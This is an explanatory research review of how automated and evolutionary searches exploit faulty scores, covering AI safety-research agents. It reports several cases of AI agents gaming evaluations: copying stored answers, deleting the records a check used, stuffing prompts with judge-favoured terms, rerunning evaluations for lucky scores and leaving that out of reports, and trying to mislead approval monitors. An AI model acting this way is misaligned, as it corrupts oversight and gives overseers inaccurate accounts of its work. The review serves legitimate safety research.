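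The lineage estimate had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.87 with the best descendant's score. To keep the test fair, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and those of the branch containing that descendant.

The low correlations for an agent's own score have causes other than deception. The starting agent has one of the lowest scores, but every later agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent in the run. This lowers the correlation even if following the score is a good strategy. Noise also lowers it. On 60 tasks, the score of an agent whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the best agents finished only 10 to 17 points above the starting one.

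The practical difference was also modest. Each system could run 800 evaluations and started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The lineage method reached 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. SICA reached 50.0%, although it broke down partway through. The order was the same on Polyglot, with 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. Following an agent's own score still produced large gains, and lineage results may be a somewhat better guide.

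A single score can also hide a loss. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with the agents they started from, running each agent eight times on the same tasks. It measured reliability (how consistently an agent succeeds) and coverage (how wide a range of tasks it can solve at all). Eight of the evolved agents improved on both measures, four improved on one and got worse on the other, and three got worse on both. Each combination of method, starting agent and benchmark had only one evolutionary run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

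### Little bloat, but much repetition

The best evidence on bloat comes from EvoTrace, a set of complete records of 121 searches that Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* The searches used four evolutionary systems and five language models, and each ran for 100 rounds. The tasks were six mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and ten programming contest problems.

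In the median run on the mathematical problems, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On the contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, length hardly changed. In the multiplexer experiments with genetic programming, by contrast, more than 99% of the code in some programs did nothing.

The usual causes of bloat are probably weaker here. Inactive code protects a program against random cuts, but a language model doesn't edit at random, and it can also remove useless code. In one EvoTrace run, deleting a program's entire final phase and changing some of its constants raised its score.

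Longer runs might still bloat. The best program was typically only six successive edits from the starting program on mathematics and four on contests, whereas genetic programming runs last hundreds or thousands of generations. Growing by a third in six edits is about 5% per edit. At that rate, a program would be more than 100 times its original length after 100 successive edits. The length figures also don't show how much of the new code was useful.

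These searches also wasted effort restoring deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds earlier. In one run, the model changed a program's cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later changed it back, and then deleted and restored the same line again.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines behind the 30% figure as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes comments, blank lines and lines that differ only in their numbers. Restoring a line can be useful if deleting it was a mistake. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because the number of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing.

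Much of the editing consisted of changes to numerical constants, which an ordinary optimizer can make with less computation. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of searches, asked a language model once which constants were worth tuning, and then had a surrogate-based optimizer try 24 settings. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the complete search, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. The search still had to find the program's basic design, so tuning could have replaced only the later rounds.

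Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model classify every edit. Tuning constants was the most common type. Replacing the core algorithm was less common but more likely to raise the score, with odds about 1.55 times as high as for other edits. But tuning was over-represented among the edits that produced a new best program.

A language model can also repeat a success more easily than random mutation can. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a model each one's original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. The parent program in the prompt already had part of that score, so the model may have recovered less than 76% of the improvement.

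### Exploits by accident and by design

The contest problems in EvoTrace come with private tests that the search does not use. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on these tests and found that performance had fallen in nine, although the public score had risen. Six of these losses were below 200 rating points, but the largest was 1,995. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 points on the private tests and another lost 1,610. The private tests reveal a false gain but not its cause. Some of these programs may have overfitted the public cases, and luck in selection may explain part of the gap.

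Other cases involve a clear fault in the evaluation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited flaws in their verifiers. Some of these flaws came from checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative could pass even if it dipped below zero between those points. Exact arithmetic or guaranteed bounds can close such gaps. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar failure in a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the records the check relied on.

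*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automatically rewriting prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one case, a second language model judged whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer added an instruction to the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with stock phrases containing terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Wahi's results come from single runs on sets of usually fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are imprecise.

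Another of Wahi's cases looks like the accidents of older evolutionary systems. The optimizer was improving the instructions for a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and one rewrite replaced the scoring guidance with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the scoring code filled in a default of 3. This happened to be closer on average to the human ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt.

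In another case, some agents copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier evaluations, which blind mutation can't do. One wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly. The reported score for these runs was 47 out of 47, while the same agent scored 68.1% without access to files.

A language model can therefore identify an answer as an exploit and give it anyway. It can also use feedback that random mutation can't. Wahi's optimizer received a diagnosis of the failed cases and the judge's verdicts on them. This helps it correct real mistakes, but also reveals which words the judge favors.

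Access to the scoring code can make exploits common. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents can read and run everything in the project, including the evaluator. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A second agent inspected each program for exploits. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of them in one set-up and 16.6% in another. If those flags were right, exploits appeared about once every 6 to 13 programs, compared with once every 100,000 attempts in the earlier example of a random mutation that triggers an error.

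The inspector flagged nothing from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The best scores support this for these two models. Without inspection, the stronger model's highest score exceeded ten billion, while the weaker model's was a plausible 2.636. But the researchers tested one problem with two runs per set-up, which is too little to establish a general trend.

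### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compared three ways to optimize a model's answers: changing its weights, choosing the best of several answers, and rewriting its prompt. It shows that the size of the change doesn't determine how badly the result can exploit a faulty score, so rewriting a prompt isn't necessarily safer than training the model just because it leaves the weights alone.

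Wahi calculated an example with five possible answers, whose average true fitness was 0.31 before optimization. In one version, the faulty score gave its highest rating to a bad answer that the model rarely produced. Choosing the highest-scoring of a growing number of answers first raised true fitness to 0.68, then lowered it to 0.10 as the bad answer appeared more often among them. Changing the prompt instead left true fitness at 0.60. The prompt could shift the answers' probabilities only to a limited extent, so it couldn't make the bad answer common enough to do the same damage.

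In the other version, the score overrated a bad answer that the model already gave half the time. The prompt now only had to make a common answer more common, and true fitness fell to 0.04. Small changes therefore protect against exploits that are rare at the start, but not against those the model already produces often.

The distributions in this example are invented, and Wahi ran no new experiments with language models. The example shows why limits on prompt edits differ from a common training safeguard, which limits changes in behaviour directly by penalizing a model for answers the original model would rarely give. A limit on edits restricts only the text, and a one-line edit can change behaviour a great deal.

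Held-out tests work with all three methods, as long as their results don't leak back into the search. With prompts, a person can also read a change and undo it. But an exploit in a shared prompt affects every later answer, while an exploit that wins a single selection affects only that answer.

### Checking candidates before they become parents

Vesper's inspector keeps any program it flags from becoming a parent, so that exploits can't spread to offspring. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the search with and without this check, and with and without giving the agents a database of earlier attempts. Every search had the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

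| Model writing the programs | Inspector | Best valid score, no database | Best valid score, with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.6360 | 2.6311 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.6272 | 2.6123 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.6359 | 2.6360 |

The inspector didn't improve the best valid score in any of these comparisons. The weaker model produced no flagged programs, and its scores were lower with inspection. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the tokens that inspection used, but each set-up had only two runs, so the differences could also be chance.

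For the searches without an inspector, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 before reporting the best one. Elementary geometry justifies an even lower limit. The circles don't overlap, so their total area $\pi\sum r_i^2$ is at most 1, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

No valid packing can score more than this, so the rule never rejects a valid solution. It takes almost no computation, but it would miss a packing that gains a little by letting circles overlap slightly.

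Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of the programs the inspector flagged were legitimate or how many exploits it missed. In one set-up, it flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If all of those were exploits and it caught 95% of exploits, it would have missed about five per run. Those five could have become parents, and a single exploit with an enormous score can dominate selection.

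In Wahi's prompt-rewriting system, a language-model reviewer reads each proposed change before the system applies it and tests the new prompt. In roughly 50 rounds, the reviewer approved at least six changes that lowered the score, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The tests caught these because the score fell, but they would have missed a change like the one that added the judge's favourite terms, since that raised the score.

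Fixed rules rejected some changes before the reviewer saw them, and the reviewer couldn't reverse those rejections. Three of the rejected changes added instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. The rules also wrongly rejected two changes for adding too many examples, because they applied a stricter limit than the one in the optimizer's instructions.

Wahi also plants a case with a wrong reference answer, which no honest agent should pass. The idea came from an accidental case of this kind, whose reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract. Passing it exposed the agents that had copied stored answers. Such a case can reveal that an agent had access to the answers even if nobody knows how it got them, but an agent that recognizes the case could fail it on purpose.

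Rewriting the judge's instructions helped little. Wahi compared the judge's ratings of 54 collections of code with reference ratings, most of which came from another model that had been tuned to match human experts. With the original instructions, the judge's rating matched the reference exactly for 25 collections. Four successive revisions of the scoring guidance never did better, and the last matched for 23. Asking the judge to give reasons before its rating raised the number to 28.

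Changes can also end up optimized for a reviewer's approval. When Wahi's reviewer rejects a change, the optimizer sees the objections and can try again, up to three times. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that reviewer better.

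## What do these findings predict for automated safety research?

AI developers hope to hand much of their safety research to language models. Any such plan includes a search in which agents try many ideas, something scores the results, and the best ideas go forward. The findings from evolutionary computation should therefore help predict what will go wrong. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 allow a first test, but both deal with problems that a program can score, and much safety research can't be scored that way.

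### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear criterion of success, so experts agree on whether an answer is right. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge even though they lack such a criterion. For example, few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much more capable one is probably one of these.

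Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, depends on many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the safety of the next. Every round ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

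One reason is that researchers can measure safety only by proxies. Nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead test its honesty, run experiments on weaker models or look for warning signs inside the network. An engineer who distrusts a simulation of a wing can build the wing and test it, but the equivalent test for a model is to deploy it, and if it is dangerous, the correction may come too late.

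Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose that 100 research reports contain 100 conspicuous errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 92 of the 120, or 77%. Now suppose that training removes 90 of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers find 11 of the remaining 30. If they still believe that they catch 77% of errors, they will conclude that about three are left, when there are actually 19. That is fewer than the 28 that survived review before training, but the reviewers greatly overestimate the improvement.

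The evidence is also correlated. Suppose ten papers each find a model safe, and each such finding is twice as likely if the model is safe. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent would conclude that the model has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and an unsafe model passes as easily as a safe one if the assumption is false. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it. Voting among GenProg's patches failed for a similar reason, since the patches shared their errors. Agents with the same weights and training data may share assumptions more often than human researchers do.

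Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike any that human reviewers have learned to look for, and may produce more work than reviewers can check. They support these arguments with examples but do not measure how often automated research misleads its reviewers.

### Five predictions

Evolutionary computation suggests more specific predictions, each of which depends on a condition.

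1. Reported gains will exceed gains on fresh tests. The best of many noisy scores is partly lucky, as Hu and Tang found for loops that rewrite instructions. The condition is that the same results both select a method and measure it.
2. Harder search will find errors in the evaluator. A longer search reaches rarer candidates, including those that score well through a fault. The condition is that nobody runs the true evaluation during the search, as in offline optimization.
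3. Ideas will narrow. Selection on one score fills a population with variants of its early winners, and a language model tends to write a few kinds of program to begin with. The condition is that nothing assigns or rewards variety.
4. Methods will grow more complex. The condition is that complexity costs nothing in the score and that adding a part is easier than finding out which parts are useless.
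5. Repairing the score will move the exploit. The condition is that some remaining fault is easier to reach than a real solution.

The prediction about inflated gains follows almost directly from arithmetic. The prediction about complexity is the least certain, because programs grew much less with language models than in genetic programming.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's April study concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

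$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, the student recovers 0.75 of the gap by scoring 75% after training on the teacher's labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

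However, the search had selected methods using the same test questions that produced the 0.97. Agents could submit answers to these questions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. They therefore applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, probably because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker there.

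Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task, but here it raised the held-out score by only half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only this method and suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements too crudely.

Each of these tests changed the task or the models as well as the questions, so none isolates the winner's curse. They do show that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on, a related weakness that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

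### Fixes for ten alignment failures

The August study gives better evidence on how much of a gain survives. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

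A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Agents maximized the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. An ordinary average would give it 40%. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

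At least part of this improvement was real. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke the misbehaviour and a judge rates the worst response from 1 to 10. The methods they chose for this test made the models safer on almost every failure and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

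Beating the original model is a weak test, so it matters how the audit results vary with leaderboard rank. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods, ranging from nearly the worst to the winner. Lower audit ratings are safer.

| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
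| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving up to the middle of the leaderboard brought nearly all of the benefit. Choosing the top method over a median one brought no detectable improvement on deception and a 0.4-point improvement on prompt injection. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, because luck mostly decides which of several similarly good methods ranks first. But the benchmarks may reward something the audits don't measure, or the audits may be too imprecise to show a small gain. With only eight methods to compare, Chen and colleagues treat the flattening as an open question.

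### What a search finds in an incomplete score

The main runs used several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues used only one, the fixes stopped transferring. A team that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap there. On the two other benchmarks for the same failure, its winning method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

In a repeat of this experiment, three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Each team had a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks, but the average change on measures a team hadn't optimized was close to zero.

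A model could score well by refusing more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, so without that check the search would have favoured the wrong methods. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

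Two longer runs show how strongly a search can favour submissions at or beyond such a limit. Twelve agents spent a week working to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, the top submission scored 48 but refused too much, and every other submission that scored above 21.6 failed the same check. The best accepted submission scored 21.6 and passed only because the lower end of its confidence interval just reached the limit.

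A check can also be too weak to detect a loss. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow detailed instructions. With 200 test questions, this check could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one passed. Any single drop could be due to chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain by chance, even though some of the ten runs started from the same model. The agents gained nothing by preventing drops too small for the check to detect.

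These results fit the prediction that search exploits whatever the evaluator fails to measure. The fixes held up best where the score combined several independent measures and worst where the agents had only one measure to satisfy.

### Narrower ideas and more complex methods

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families. When all nine agents started from the same instructions, their ideas soon clustered in a few families, such as training the student on its own answers. When each agent received its own vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, their ideas stayed spread out. Compared with the human baseline, the undirected team recovered almost three times as much of the gap, and the directed team recovered over four times as much. Each condition had only one team, so chance may account for some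 of the difference.

The August study also produced a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking, 95% did. Starting with more variety didn't help here, though. Chen and colleagues gave some jailbreak teams five different ideas from human researchers, one per agent, but these teams lost their extra variety within about 20 methods and ended no better than teams given no ideas. By then, their methods were about as concentrated as a 92% to 8% split between two families. This comparison had seven runs of each kind, so it is stronger evidence than the single pair of teams in April. But the agents were free to abandon the ideas they received, and evidently did, so the experiment doesn't show what lasting variety would achieve.

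Another experiment resembled novelty search. Agents could train a method only if a language model rated it as sufficiently surprising. On power seeking, the winning method scored about as well on the benchmarks as the winner of an ordinary run and was much safer in audits. On sycophancy, it scored higher than the ordinary winner but did worse in audits, where it barely improved on the original model. The benchmark scores did not predict which method would do better in audits in either case.

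The two studies found different trends in complexity. In the April study, methods became more complex at first and then levelled off while their scores kept rising. In the August study, complexity rose throughout the run on all ten failures. More complex methods had higher scores overall, but mainly because complexity and scores both increased with time. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship was weaker or reversed, so much of the added complexity probably did little to improve scores.

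Pruning may explain this, since Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed those that didn't. The prediction depends on useless parts surviving as long as they do no harm, and pruning undermines that condition. Differences in measurement may also contribute. The April study counted lines of code and had a model rate complexity, while the August study rated written descriptions.

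### Exploits that move

Agents gamed the tasks even though Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into making them hard to game. Some found patterns in the data that predicted the right answers. Others kept the luckiest of many random runs, or obtained correct answers without using the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

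A separate set of harder test questions, meant to differ from the training data, didn't expose every exploit. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on these questions because the same patterns held there. Anthropic disqualified the exploits it detected.

The August study closed many of these routes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of answers, a monitor read the code before each run, and the operating system blocked access to the unseen benchmark. Another monitor later flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had evaluated the same model again in the hope of a better score. If one method's score has a standard deviation of three points, the best of five evaluations will average 3.5 points too high. One of these repeats got a lucky score that put its method in the top three for its failure. Other agents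 imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, but none of those methods ranked that high.

This is what one would expect if exploits move to the faults that remain after repairs, since repairs can't remove noise from a finite test. The two studies used different tasks and different versions of Claude, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only what the monitor caught, partly by reading the agents' reasoning.

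In a separate test, agents from two companies exploited noise to raise their scores. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When progress stalled, both reran almost identical training and kept the best results, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. After Owen and Bye removed these gains and allowed for slower training, the better of the two techniques achieved 15% of the improvement in the human paper.

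### Research without a score

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a number to maximize. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, instead graded models by hand on tasks from their own work, using the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement.

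One failure closely matches the concern of Bowkis and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked and the 22% figure was correct, so only someone who questioned the set-up would have noticed the mistake.

Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Scores on crisp tasks therefore don't reliably rank models on fuzzy ones. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They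 also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a reviewer. The evidence is limited, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and all the work came from one organization.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Unlike random mutation, which has no information about the goal, a language model can read a description of the goal, study earlier research and propose methods with a rationale. This makes real solutions easier to find, so a search is less likely to end with an exploit. That may be why the August agents found fixes that held up in audits, while GenProg mostly disabled features.

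Agents can also learn from the details of a failure. Suppose a promising method scores badly because one setting made its training unstable. An evolutionary algorithm uses only the low score and may discard the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found this to be a reason to let agents direct their own search rather than use evolutionary selection of ideas.

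Unlike mutation, agents also often explain what they are doing. One agent in the August study described rerunning a model as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which made the exploit easy to identify. This advantage lasts only as long as models write such explanations, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

In other respects, language models are harder to select safely than evolved programs. Ofria's digital organisms came to behave differently in a test because blind selection favoured it. A language model can infer from the conversation that it is being tested. If training against an audit teaches a model to recognize audits, its rating improves while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. In the runs that optimized audit ratings directly, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased signs that the model knew it was being tested. The judge looked for those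 signs in the audit conversations, so it could miss awareness that a model doesn't express.

The agent doing the research can also reason about its reviewers. In eight of the 39 flagged attempts in August, the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. None of the eight reached the top three, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The case for optimism

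Automated research can be useful even with these faults. Human researchers also report lucky results, follow fashions and trust flawed measures, so it's fair to compare the agents with them. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

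That comparison favours the agents in two ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150. Still, being able to try many methods easily is valuable when the measure is sound. The studies suggest dividing the work so that people design the measures and agents look for methods that satisfy them. In Anthropic's view, the bottleneck in alignment research could then shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

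The same approach may work on stronger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in audits, compared with 72% for the released model. This took 60 hours and more than 50 attempts. The search used those same audits to choose among attempts, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high, and the audits covered only ten kinds of failure.

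Progress on crisp problems might also help with fuzzy ones. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that works across many fields could train models to judge research that people find hard to assess. Such a method would have to transfer more reliably than the April methods did.

Bowkis and colleagues could accept all of these results, because their argument concerns the work that remains after scoring. Someone still has to decide whether ten benchmarks cover the failures that matter, and whether a safe result in an audit implies safe behaviour in use. Chen and colleagues agree that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their report has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

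The disagreement is therefore about how much of this judgement people can make checkable. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue and a person decides. Like coevolved tests, debate uses one search to find mistakes in the other. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing versions have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

They also suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The known result then provides a true evaluation of a fuzzy task, which a search against a proxy lacks. Owen and Bye's test used this design for a training technique. But such problems don't stay usable for long. Before Owen and Bye finished their report, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the paper describing the technique.
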